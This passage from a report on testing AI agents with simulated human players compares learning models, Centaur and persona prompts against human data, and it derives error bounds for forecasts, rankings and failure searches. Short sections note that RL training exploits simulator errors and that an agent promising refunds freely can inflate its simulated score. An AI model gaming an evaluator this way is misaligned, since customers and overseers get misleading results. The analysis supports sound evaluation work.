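Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder forecast each session by simulating it with a learning model, using only the session's rules and match lengths and parameters fitted to other sessions. The model's typical error in average cooperation was 11.7 percentage points. Simply predicting the average of the other sessions had an error of 22.7 points, and the best of several machine-learning methods had an error of 12.0, not significantly worse than the learning model's. For the round-by-round path of cooperation, the learning model's error was 17.6 points.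 More complicated versions of the model, such as one in which players also learned how to respond later in a match, did no better or only marginally better.

The model also forecast well when fitted to the first halves of some sessions and tested on the second halves of others. Its error was 14.8 points, against 15.9 for the best machine-learning method. This is useful evidence for testers because a model that drifted when run on its own would have done badly.

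The ranking was different for one-step prediction. The learning model predicted 87.6% of moves correctly, only three points more than the rule that people repeat their last move, while boosted trees, a machine-learning method, reached 90.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the machine-learning methods that forecast sessions were trained on session-level data, not on individual moves. However, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also combined the two approaches, using the learning model to predict the opening moves and machine learning to predict the rest, and the forecasts hardly improved.

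Allowing for three types of player cut the log-loss for the next move from 0.321 to 0.288, but allowing for two types left the error in average cooperation unchanged at 11.7 points. A tester who judged models by average cooperation would therefore see no reason to include different types of player, and could underrate agents that adapt to the individual.

### A good average from a model that ignores its opponent

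Nay and Vorobeychik tested how accurately the same models predicted individual moves and simulated whole games. They held out each of the 30 versions of the game in turn, fitted the models to the other 29, and ran both tests on the held-out version.

| Model | Hit rate after the first round | Typical error, average cooperation | Typical error, cooperation path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86% | 12.6 points | 14.9 points |
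| Same, without a separate formula for the first move | 85% | 13.6 points | 16.3 points |
| Rules of the game only, ignoring all moves | 68% | 11.3 points | 15.4 points |
| Self-tuning EWA | 62% | 19.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Average cooperation in the other games | 62% | 20.3 points | 22.4 points |

The model that ignored all earlier moves was 18 points worse than the full model at predicting the next move, but slightly better at forecasting average cooperation. Its advantage in forecasting could be due to chance, though its forecasts were clearly not much worse than the full model's. It would be useless as a simulated player, because it would cooperate just as often with an agent that always defects as with one that always cooperates.

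Self-tuning EWA did badly partly because it could use the payoffs but not other features of the games, such as how long they were likely to last. It predicted only 48% of first moves correctly. The result is better evidence about the effect of using a learning rule without a good model of opening play than about how people learn.

The full model's paths were usually realistic, but in four of the 30 games the predicted path was negatively correlated with the real one, meaning cooperation tended to rise when the model predicted a fall, or the reverse.

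In *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020) used the same collection of data to train several kinds of learning algorithm to copy people. An algorithm earned a reward whenever its choice matched the person's. The researchers trained the algorithms on 8,000 sequences of play, then stopped the learning and compared them with people on 257 others. People's cooperation fell slowly from about 70% to about 40%, while the reinforcement-learning algorithms, including the widely used Q-learning, had settled on always defecting.

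The reward may be part of the explanation. If a person cooperates 40% of the time in some situation, an algorithm rewarded for matching their moves scores highest by always defecting there, so it reproduces none of their cooperation. Simulated players should draw their moves from the predicted probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one.

Some simpler algorithms reproduced the decline even though they ignored the history of moves and tracked only the rewards from each action. Lin and colleagues suggest that people may ignore the history too. That doesn't follow from a matching average, and it is hard to reconcile with how strongly people's choices in the larger data set depended on the previous round. Two other algorithms chose at random throughout and still had low prediction errors, because 50% is never far from a path that falls from 70% to 40%. Lin and colleagues noticed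 this only when they looked at the paths.

### Attackers against an adaptive defence

In all of these experiments, people played against other people. In *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues (2019) had people and models play against the same computer opponents, which is much closer to an agent test. They recruited 304 people to act as hackers. In each of 50 rounds, the player attacked one of five computers or passed. The defence had turned some of the computers into decoys, and players lost points for attacking them.

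Each person faced one of three defences. A fixed defence always protected the same computers, and people scored 612 points against it on average. A randomising defence chose its decoys at random, with fixed probabilities, and people scored 248. An adaptive defence favoured decoys that had caught the attacker before but still tried others, and people scored 173.

Gutierrez and colleagues then ran five models of the attacker 100 times against each defence. They compared the models with people on how often they switched targets overall, after hitting a decoy and after a success, and on how often they chose the best target. Thompson sampling and instance-based learning came closest to people against the adaptive defence. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each computer, draws one at random from each range and attacks the computer whose draw gives the highest expected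 profit. Instance-based learning is a model of memory in which the attacker recalls the results of similar past attacks and gives more weight to recent ones.

Thompson sampling matched people's overall rate of switching best. But it averaged 332 points against the adaptive defence, almost twice as many as people did, while instance-based learning averaged 199. Thompson sampling switched about as often as people, but to better options.

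The attacker's score matters most to someone testing the defence. Thompson sampling would overstate the damage by 159 points, more than twice the real difference between the adaptive and randomising defences. A test that used it could rank the two defences wrongly unless the error was similar against both.

Instance-based learning had an advantage in this comparison because Gutierrez and colleagues fitted its parameters separately to people's play against each defence. The fitted values varied a lot. The rate at which memories fade was 0.1 for the adaptive defence and 1.2 for the fixed one. A developer with a new defence would have no human play to fit and would have to guess the values.

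### Competitions to predict choices

Researchers who propose a model usually also choose the data and the score used to test it. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) describes contests designed to avoid this. In the contest on learning, students chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons, one with a guaranteed payoff and one with a risky payoff, and saw only the result of the button they pressed. The organisers published the results for 60 such problems. Other teams then submitted programs to predict how often new students would choose the risky button in 60 new problems.

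Researchers can express a model's score as an equivalent number of observations, which is how many people they would have to test on a problem for those people's average to be as accurate as the model's prediction.

| Model | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|
| Organisers' best model: recalls a small sample of past results, always including the latest | 47.2 |
| Winning entry: a general model of human memory | 32.5 |
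| Reinforcement rule adjusted for how variable the payoffs are | 22.9 |
| Always predicting 50% | 6.8 |
| Basic reinforcement rule | 4.3 |

The basic reinforcement rule did worse than always predicting 50%, even though the organisers had fitted it to very similar problems. Of the three best entries, the winner had the poorest fit to the published data, which supports the advice to test models on held-out data. The best models predicted about as accurately as an experiment with a few dozen participants per problem, and running them takes almost no resources.

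The contest scored only the overall rate of risk-taking, though. A simulated player could match that rate by taking the risk in the first 40 rounds and never again, even though real people go back and forth. A later contest, described in *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games* (Erev, Ert and Roth, 2010), used games in which four players each decide whether to enter a market that pays less as more of them enter. It scored models on entry rates, average payoffs and how often players changed their choice, separately for each half of the game.

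Erev and colleagues' own trial models show why several measures are needed. One reinforcement rule scored 1.8 for how often players changed their choice in the second half, close to the best model's 1.1 (lower is better). For entry rates in the same rounds, it scored 10.3, against the best model's 1.5. Erev and colleagues later published a correction to the paper, so the exact figures need some caution. The best model included a tendency to repeat the last choice unless recent results were surprising. People repeated their last choice in 75% of rounds and picked the option that would have paid best in the previous round in 67%.

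The 2018 contest had separate tasks for predicting a population's average behaviour and an individual's behaviour, as Plonsky, Apel and colleagues explained in *2018 Choice Prediction Competition (CPC18)*. The winning entry used a psychological model's predictions as inputs to a machine-learning algorithm, as Plonsky and colleagues describe in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. People in these contests chose between gambles or played games with each other, so the results don't show how well the models would react to an AI agent.

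### Checking how the model responds

A tester can learn more from one-step accuracy by calculating it separately for each move the opponent might just have made. In the example of the two sellers, the "repeat" model has a hit rate of 100% after a fair price and 0% after an overcharge. This split needs no extra data if the record includes the opponent's moves, and it matters most for the moves that the tested agent will make often. It can't measure responses to kinds of behaviour that the record doesn't contain.

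Even the split can mislead, because in recorded games the opponent's moves are partly reactions to the person. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder warn of such selection effects in their data. People whose partners often defect may defect a lot themselves. If so, their response to a defection is a poor guide to how a more cooperative person would respond, and a model fitted to the recorded games will underestimate how forgiving cooperative people are.

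Testers can fix this by choosing the opponent's moves at random, at least in some rounds, so that every kind of person meets every kind of treatment. For example, if the computer chose at random whether to defect in round three, a tester could compare what people and the model do in rounds four to ten. The comparison would also reveal delayed reactions, such as a grudge that lasts for several rounds, which a model that looks back only one round can't reproduce.

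## Language models as simulated players

The fitted models described so far need records of people playing the same game or one much like it. A large language model can play a new game from a written description of the rules, because its training text contains so much about what people do and why. This makes language models attractive for testing agents when no human data exist, but without such data a tester can't check whether the model plays as people would.

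### From prompt to move

FAIRGAME is a typical program for running games between language models. In each round, it writes a prompt for each player with the rules, any hints about the player's personality, and the full history of moves and payoffs (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*). Each model replies in ordinary text. The program extracts a move from each reply, calculates the payoffs, and adds the round to the history before writing the next prompts. The simulated customers in tests like τ-bench work similarly, but their prompts contain a customer's instructions instead of the rules of a game.

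A persona prompt also describes who the player is. In *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) compared three levels of detail: no description, a role (an expert in game theory or a novice), and a role with an elaborate biography. In some versions, the model also had to answer three questions before choosing a move: what kind of situation this was, what kind of person it was, and what such a person should do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told their models to act as human decision-makers with a limited ability to work out the best strategy. They called the two moves "blue" and "yellow" so the models would be less likely to recognise the game from their training text.

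A language model's choice is partly random. The model scores every possible next piece of text, and the program draws one using the same choice formula as EWA, with scores instead of attractions. The choice sensitivity is 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature. If a model cooperates 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will cooperate 69% of the time at 0.5 and almost always near 0. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable will get a player that never makes the less likely move, though real people often do.

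The wording of the prompt matters too. Huynh and colleagues ran the same games in English and Vietnamese and found that changing the language sometimes affected play as much as changing the model did. A tester who translates a prompt may unintentionally change how the simulated player behaves.

### Does reading the history count as learning?

A language model's weights stay fixed during a game. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that such a model is frozen and doesn't learn from its environment in any meaningful way. This is less of a problem for a tester than it sounds, because EWA's parameters and a recurrent network's weights also stay fixed during a game. Those models "learn" only in the sense that earlier rounds affect later choices, and a language model with the history in its prompt learns in the same sense.

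The bigger difference is how much of the past the model keeps. EWA reduces it to a few attractions, which usually fade, and a recurrent network reduces it to a short list of numbers. A language model receives every earlier round word for word. Orr and colleagues describe this as a practically unlimited working memory. In a test reported in *Science* magazine's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a language model trained to imitate people could recall up to 256 digits, while people can usually remember about seven.

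If a tested agent cheats in round three and then behaves well for forty rounds, many people would have forgotten the details, but the prompt of a language model simulating a player would still contain them. The old round may not affect the model's choice, since training on human choices could teach it to give old events as little weight as people do. A tester can check this only by comparing the model's play with people's.

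### Centaur

The model in the digit test was Centaur, a language model trained on human choices and introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built its training data by rewriting 160 psychology experiments as text, with one document for each participant. In one experiment, the text states how leafy and branchy a tree is, whether the participant chose to plant it, and how many points they earned. The collection covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices.

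Binz and colleagues then took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it to predict the participants' choices but not the surrounding text. This is behaviour cloning, except that the network starts with language ability and broad general knowledge. They kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained only added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

On participants left out of its training data, Centaur's average log-loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64% would score 0.44, and the other two scores correspond to 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

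The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur, because each specialised model had to use one set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers typically fit such models to each participant separately. Centaur had each participant's earlier choices in its prompt, so it could adjust its predictions to that person.

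Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were missing from its training data. In one, people chose between three options with uncertain rewards, while the most similar training experiment had two. Centaur's log-loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialised model fitted to the two-option version and 1.10 for random guessing. Such results suggest that a language model can still predict people's choices after a change of rules that leaves a formula little better than guessing. However, the training data mostly concern individual learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues name economic games among the areas they still want to add. Centaur did well when they tested it on data from economic games, but they have much more evidence for people choosing alone.

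They also ran Centaur by itself, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. In the horizon task, players choose repeatedly between two slot machines, with either one or six free choices in each game. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and the spread of scores was almost the same. In another task, some people repeat whatever paid off, some work out which first move makes a reward likely, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated players included all three types.

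Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task, and their results were much less favorable to Centaur. People explore more when they have six choices ahead of them and then settle on the better machine, so their share of good choices rises. Centaur's simulated players showed neither pattern to a comparable degree. Simulated players can earn about as much as people on average even if their choices change differently over the game, as in the prisoner's dilemma forecasts. This result is harder to reconcile with Binz and colleagues' finding that Centaur explored about as much as people. The two teams measured exploration differently, which may account for some of the disagreement.

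In a second test, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until their payout rates swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur was better than plain Llama at predicting the next choice, but it adapted less to the swap when it played by itself. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. The comparison data came from a learning rule rather than from people, so the test can't show exactly how far Centaur was from human play, although people normally switch after several rounds.

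The third test was a card-sorting task that was not in Centaur's training data. Players must work out an unstated rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one. A simulated customer with these faults might hardly react if an agent started to treat it badly.

### Explaining the mind and testing an agent

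Many of Centaur's critics mainly question whether it explains how people think. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that a successful prediction is not an explanation. Orr and colleagues add that Centaur could probably learn to fit almost any regular pattern, including ones that no serious theory of the mind would allow, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. Scientists can therefore learn little about how people's minds work from a good fit, and a bad one wouldn't show them which idea to give up.

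In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that Centaur's performance doesn't require a human-like mechanism. An aeroplane and a bird both fly, but by different means, so it would be a mistake to explain one by the other. To support their argument, they gave other language models information about how a well-known psychology task works, without training them on people's choices in it. Some of these models predicted those choices about as well as Centaur did.

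A tester can accept all of this, because a simulated customer that haggles like a person is useful however it works internally. Da Pelo and colleagues' result could also help testers, since it suggests that a description of the task can sometimes replace a large collection of human choices. But the task is standard in psychology, and the models' training text probably included many articles about it, so the same approach may work less well for a new product with unfamiliar rules.

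A model's mechanisms matter to a tester if it predicts well for reasons that will stop holding when the agent changes. Two studies that altered Centaur's prompts raise this concern. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models came from patterns in the sequence of each person's choices. Centaur beat those models even when the prompt contained no task, and lost to them in some tasks when the history of choices was missing.

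Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with a command to always answer "J". A model that followed the new instructions would have predicted J every time and matched the participants' choices poorly. Centaur still predicted those choices better than the specialised models did in all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the list of past choices, it still outperformed them in two. Centaur did better with the original instructions than with any of the altered prompts, so it made some use of the instructions.

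The order to answer J is not a very fair test, though, because the prompt below it still showed a participant choosing other letters. A sensible person asked to predict the next choice might also conclude that this participant was ignoring the order. The list of bare choices is more worrying for testers, because a model that relies on habits such as repeating or alternating could fail in the same way as the "repeat" model of the weekly customer. A more direct test would change the payoffs for both Centaur and a new group of people and compare how their choices shifted.

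Centaur's developers have said little in reply to these two studies. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* and had received no response by publication. Their original article partly addresses the question of explanation by using Centaur to find theories. Binz and colleagues had another language model suggest a rule for how people choose between two products with expert ratings. They then revised the rule after looking at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. The revised rule fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and people can understand it.

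In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from Centaur's choices in fifty simulated experiments, and the researchers tested these theories on ten experiments with people. They report that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. The test compared how often people chose one option over another with how often the theories predicted they would, so it supports the realism of Centaur's average choices, but not of how its play changes with experience.

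### Average behaviour

Most developers rely on a prompt instead of training a language model on human choices. Trencsenyi and colleagues tested prompting in a guessing game where two players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two-thirds of their average wins. With two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice. But only 12% of students and 38% of experts chose it, and the average guess was 29.

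Researchers often describe guesses in this game by levels of reasoning. A player who expects an opponent to guess at random, averaging 50, picks 33. A player who expects an opponent to pick 33 picks 22, and so on. With a biography and the three questions, the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku came within 0.02 levels of the human average. The same additions moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, further from people. Testers therefore can't assume that a richer persona or a stronger model will give more realistic averages.

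Self-tuning EWA did worse than the language models, with an average guess of 11. The game had only one round, so this result does not measure how well self-tuning EWA represents learning. Its guesses depended entirely on its starting attractions and choice sensitivity, and Trencsenyi and colleagues took those settings from research on games with more players.

An average can also look right while the behaviour behind it is wrong. Gao and Raffo had five small open models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma under two conditions. In one, both players kept the same partner and had the history of their games in the prompt. In the other, a player with memory was told that its opponent would change from round to round, and faced a player without memory. Gao and Raffo compared cooperation rates with those from an earlier experiment on people:

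| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Phi-mini | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |

When partners changed, people cooperated about half as often, but Phi cooperated nearly twice as often. A tester who looked only at the average over the two conditions would miss this difference and think Phi a fairly good substitute for people, because on average people cooperated 42% of the time and Phi 39%.

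These models are small and well behind the best ones available in 2026, so their rates are little evidence of what newer models would do. The experiment also provides little evidence of how the models respond to being exploited. Two players that always cooperate will reach 100%, as will two that start by cooperating but would retaliate at once against a defection. A tester would need to test each model against an opponent that sometimes defects.

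### Differences between people

A hundred runs of one language model do not simulate a hundred different people. In Gao and Raffo's experiment, Qwen made the same choice in every round. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six larger models with people in rock-paper-scissors. The next move depended detectably on whether the player had just won, lost or tied for 36 of 90 people (40%) and in 63 of 126 model runs (50%), a difference that could be due to chance. But the models followed such habits more rigidly than people did.

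Developers can try to restore the variety by giving each simulated person a different persona. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when the personas describe real people. The researchers built personas for 500 members of a Dutch panel that answers surveys year after year, using background facts and answers given before 2023. Three language models then used the personas to predict each person's later answers.

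The table shows the results for one of the models, GPT-5.4, on the panel's regular surveys. The distance measures how much the spread of predicted answers to each question differs from the spread of real answers, and would be 0 if the two were identical.

| Information in the prompt | Answers predicted exactly | Distance from the real spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.53 |
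| Background facts, such as age and household | 50.7% | 0.38 |
| Background and a summary of past answers | 52.1% | 0.34 |
| The same, plus the past answers closest in meaning to the question | 53.1% | 0.31 |

Personal information brought the spread of answers much closer to reality, but made predictions for individuals only about five percentage points more accurate. Errors about individuals can cancel out in the population totals, as when a model wrongly predicts "yes" for one person and "no" for another.

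The personas also failed to reproduce groups of similar people. Jia and colleagues separately sorted the real respondents and the personas into groups by their answers, then measured how well the two groupings agreed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nine of the twelve combinations of model and persona scored 0.00, and the best scored 0.13. A company that wanted to test its agent on each of its main types of customer couldn't rely on such personas to identify those types.

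Predictions were most accurate for questions that most people answer alike and least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers, who may well be the ones an agent handles badly. Surveys also have no opponent or payoffs, so even a persona that predicts survey answers accurately might not bargain like the person it describes.

### Change over rounds

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment that Zheng and colleagues used for comparison, people cooperated 37.6% of the time when each round had a three-in-four chance of being followed by another. When they knew the game would last exactly four rounds, they cooperated 21.4% of the time, even though the expected length was the same. The language models also cooperated more when they might meet the same player again, but they generally adapted less than people did to changes in their situation.

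Rock-paper-scissors shows how much this can matter to a test. Zheng and colleagues had people and language models play against two simple programs. One repeated its move after a win, and after a loss switched to the move that beats its previous one. The other repeated its move after a loss, and after a win switched to the move that its previous one beats. Treated as tested agents, the programs got these results:

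| Program | Average lead over people | Average lead over language models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a win | −6.3 points | −14.6 points |
| Repeats after a loss | −24.7 points | +15.6 points |

A developer who tested both programs on the language models would choose the one that repeats after a loss. Against people, that program did far worse than the other. Testing on any one of the six models would have led to the same wrong choice. This agreement is striking, although each model's average probably comes from only a few games.

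People did well against the second program because it repeats a losing move. Anyone who has just beaten it can win again with the same move, and people often repeat a winning move. Most of the language models didn't exploit this. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did worst, losing by 53 points on average.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. They were given prompts based on the instructions for human participants and had no further training on human play. Newer models may do better, and so might models trained as Centaur was. Before relying on a model, a developer could have it play a few simple programs like these and compare its results with people's. This check needs far less human data than fitting a model from scratch, and it would have revealed the wrong ranking here.

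## How much model error each kind of test can bear

No model predicts people perfectly, so a tester needs to know how much its errors can change a test's result. An error that barely affects a comparison of two similar agents can ruin an agent trained on the same model.

### Forecasting a score

Suppose people with a certain history cooperate 70% of the time, while the model cooperates 72%. The model's error in that situation, e, is 0.02. (With more than two possible moves, e is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.) Suppose the tested agent earns between 0 and 1 point per round.

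Now imagine a person and the model each playing T rounds against a copy of the agent, with their random choices matched as closely as possible. If they have made the same moves so far, the chance that they differ in the next round is at most e. By round t, the chance that they have differed at least once is therefore at most t × e. Until they differ, the agent earns the same from both, and afterwards its earnings differ by at most 1 point a round. Adding up the rounds gives:

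error in total score ≤ e × (1 + 2 + … + T) = e × T(T+1)/2

With e = 0.02 and ten rounds, the forecast is off by at most 1.1 points out of 10.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call results of this kind simulation lemmas. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a sharper version, in which the chance of having differed by round t is at most 1 − (1−e)ᵗ, which can never exceed 1. They also construct a case that reaches this limit. In a customer version of it, a real customer buys every week, which earns the agent 1 point each time, while the simulated customer has a 2% chance each week of leaving for good. The forecast is much better if the simulated customer only skips a week and then comes back:

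| Weeks | Error if the simulated customer skips a week | Error if the simulated customer leaves for good | Limit from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 57.5 | 101 |

At 100 weeks the simple formula is useless because the highest possible score is only 100. The table also shows that the same e can produce very different forecast errors, depending on whether a wrong move has lasting effects, as it often does with human learners.

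Many agent tests record only success or failure at the end of a conversation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a general rule that the difference between two scores is limited by the distance between the two distributions of whole histories. Over T exchanges with a model error of e in each, the predicted success rate can therefore be off by up to T × e, which is 20 percentage points for ten exchanges and e = 0.02. To guarantee a forecast within two points, e would have to be 0.002. The two ways of fitting the prisoner's dilemma model put the chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation at 96.6% and 99.5%, so at least one of them was off by more than a point (0.01) in the most common friendly situation.

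Because the worst-case error grows with the square of the simulation's length, researchers who train agents on learned models sometimes run the model for fewer than ten steps at a time, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A tester could similarly start the simulated customer in the middle of a real conversation and simulate only the next three exchanges. With e = 0.02, the worst-case error over those three exchanges is 0.12 points out of 3. However, the real part of the conversation would have involved an older agent.

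### What log-loss guarantees

Testers usually measure log-loss, not e. A model's log-loss has two parts. One is the unpredictability of people, which even a perfect model could not remove. The other is the excess caused by the model's errors, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns this excess into a limit on e:

e ≤ √(excess / 2)

The excess is in nats, the unit of log-loss when it uses natural logarithms. An excess of 0.01 nats in every round allows an e of 0.07, for which the simple formula gives a limit of 3.9 points out of 10. Adding up the excess over the rounds before converting it gives a tighter limit. After t rounds the total excess is 0.01t, so the distributions of histories differ by at most √(0.01t / 2), which is 7% after one round and 22% after ten. The sum over ten rounds is about 1.6 points out of 10. Halving this limit would require reducing the excess to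 a quarter of its size.

This guarantee is hard to use in practice because nobody knows how unpredictable people are. Comparing a model with a better one gives only a lower limit on its excess log-loss, but the guarantee needs an upper limit. In the prisoner's dilemma data, for example, allowing for three types of player cut the log-loss by 0.033 nats. The simpler model's excess was therefore at least that large, and no guarantee for it could be better than 2.9 points out of 10.

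All of these limits describe worst cases, in which every error pushes the score in the same direction. Real errors partly cancel, so a large excess in a model means only that the forecast might be bad. To find out whether it is, a tester needs to compare the model with real people.

### Errors count where the agent goes

The limits hold only if e is the average error over the histories that this agent produces. The average error over the recorded games can be much lower. In the weekly customer example, the "repeat" model has an error of 0.1 after a fair price and 0.9 after an overcharge. One price in ten in the record was an overcharge, so the average error there is 0.18. Against an agent that always overcharges, the error is 0.9 after every sale.

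*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of the lemma with one error term for how wrong the model is on the recorded data and another for how much the tested agent differs from whoever produced that data. More data of the same kind can shrink only the first term.

The model doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. A lemma in *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) requires accuracy only for the strategy under test, and one in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the model's error over the situations that the agent reaches in the simulation. This suggests that a tester could estimate the relevant error cheaply, and without exposing anyone to the agent, by stopping simulated conversations at random points, showing them to real people and asking what they would do next. The answers would still be imperfect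 evidence, since people who read about an overcharge may take it more calmly than people who have paid one.

### Ranking agents

The simulated score of an agent A can be split into three parts:

simulated score of A = real score of A + b + d(A)

Here b is an error shared by all the agents, and d(A) is an error specific to A. When a tester compares two agents, b cancels. Suppose A really succeeds with 70% of customers and B with 66%. A simulated customer who is too easily satisfied might raise both rates by 15 points, to 85% and 81%, leaving A's lead unchanged. But if the simulated customer also never checks whether a promised refund arrives, and B promises refunds freely, B might gain another 6 points and score higher than A, 87% to 85%.

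The errors that matter in a ranking are those that favour one style of agent. They do the least harm when the agents are nearly the same. If two versions of a chatbot differ only in how they answer refund questions, every conversation without a refund question contributes equally to both scores, however unrealistic the simulated customer is. Agents built on different language models can differ in any conversation, so these errors can affect the whole comparison.

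A ranking is also harder to get right when the real differences are small, as one comparison shows. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which nine language models tutored 107 people in maths or helped them write documents. They then compared people's ratings of the models with ratings from conversations with eleven versions of a simulated user. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the simulated users scored between 0.85 and 0.97 for tutoring, but only between 0.17 and 0.47 for document writing.

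In document writing, people rated all the assistants about equally except two weak ones. The ordinary correlation, which reflects the size of the gaps between ratings, was between 0.86 and 0.96 for this task. The simulated users could probably spot the weak assistants but not put the others in order. Simulation error isn't entirely to blame, because a second group of people might not have reproduced the order either.

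### Looking for failures

A search for failures needs the least accuracy if it finds one, because a single plausible conversation is enough to prove a fault. A search that finds nothing needs more. Suppose that 400 simulated conversations produce no failures. By a standard statistical rule, the failure rate with these simulated customers is then below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. But if 2% of real customers behave in a way that the simulated ones never do, and the agent fails with all of them, the real failure rate is at least 2%. Under the general limit, with e = 0.02 over ten exchanges, an agent that never fails in simulation could fail in up to 18% of real conversations.

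What the tester needs is coverage, meaning that every kind of real conversation has a reasonable chance of occurring in the simulation. If the model produces each of them at least a tenth as often as people do, the real failure rate can't be more than ten times the simulated one:

real failure rate ≤ c × simulated failure rate

Here c is the largest factor by which the model underestimates the probability of any conversation. In the 400-conversation example, c = 10 would put the real rate below 7.5%. The factor is large for a language model run at a temperature of 0 and for personas that all behave alike.

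Over-representing unusual people does little harm when the goal is to find failures. Testers should include far more angry, confused and dishonest customers than the company has. The overall failure rate in the test then won't predict the rate among real customers, but testers who record the rate for each type of customer and know how common each type is can still forecast the real rate with a weighted average.

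### Choosing among many agents

Selecting the agent with the highest simulated score magnifies error. Suppose 100 agents are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the winner's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, or 7.5 percentage points if the standard deviation is three points. The average error in the winner's score is 1.5 standard deviations with ten agents and 3.2 with 1,000.

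When the agents differ in quality, choosing the winner can still help. If their real quality varies as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average agent is real. Choosing the winner then gains 1.8 standard deviations of quality, compared with 2.5 for choosing the truly best agent. If the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of quality, only a tenth of the lead is real, and the gain falls to 0.8.

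Some of the error comes from chance in which conversations occurred. Rerunning the test on the winning agent with new conversations removes that part of the exaggeration in its score, but not the part caused by a quirk of the simulated person, because the winner will benefit from the same quirk again.

RL training is a much larger search, and it steers the agent towards the model's errors wherever they raise the score. But Lobel and Parr's analysis gives a limit on how much worse the trained agent can do with people than the best possible agent. The trained agent scores at least as well in simulation, so if it does worse with people, its simulated score must be too high, the best agent's too low, or both. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the two forecast errors, or 2.2 points out of 10 in the earlier example.

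However, this limit requires e to be small on the histories of both agents, and nobody knows in advance which strategy training will find. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail in one situation that the agent learns to revisit. They propose to choose the model by its worst case instead:

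minimise, over models, the largest value of | real score − simulated score | for any agent

Researchers can use RL to search for the agent with the largest gap, with the model's error at each step as the reward. In experiments on control tasks, this approach cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the situations that mattered most. In those tasks, a researcher can collect new data whenever the search finds a situation where the model predicts poorly. Correcting a model of people this way requires recruiting participants each time and exposing them to an agent designed to provoke behaviour the model doesn't predict.

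### Better for training, worse for evaluation

A simulated person who behaves exactly as people do in every situation is good for all four uses. With an imperfect one, a developer may have to choose between realistic behaviour and accurate scores, because two errors can offset each other. For example, a simulated customer who is too patient but too hard to please may give an agent the right success rate. Training the agent with that simulated customer would teach it to waste customers' time.

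Bernard and Balog tested whether simulators that behave more like users also give more accurate success rates. They used records of conversations in five settings, including bus timetables, restaurants and shopping. For each setting, they built a reference population of users and compared four simulators with it. They compared which action users took after each action of the agent, the sequence of actions in whole conversations, and the success rate. In six of ten comparisons, the ranking by similarity of behaviour was negatively correlated with the ranking by accuracy of the success rate. In one setting, one simulator behaved more realistically than another by both measures of behaviour, but its success rate was off by 80 percentage points and the other's was off by 20.

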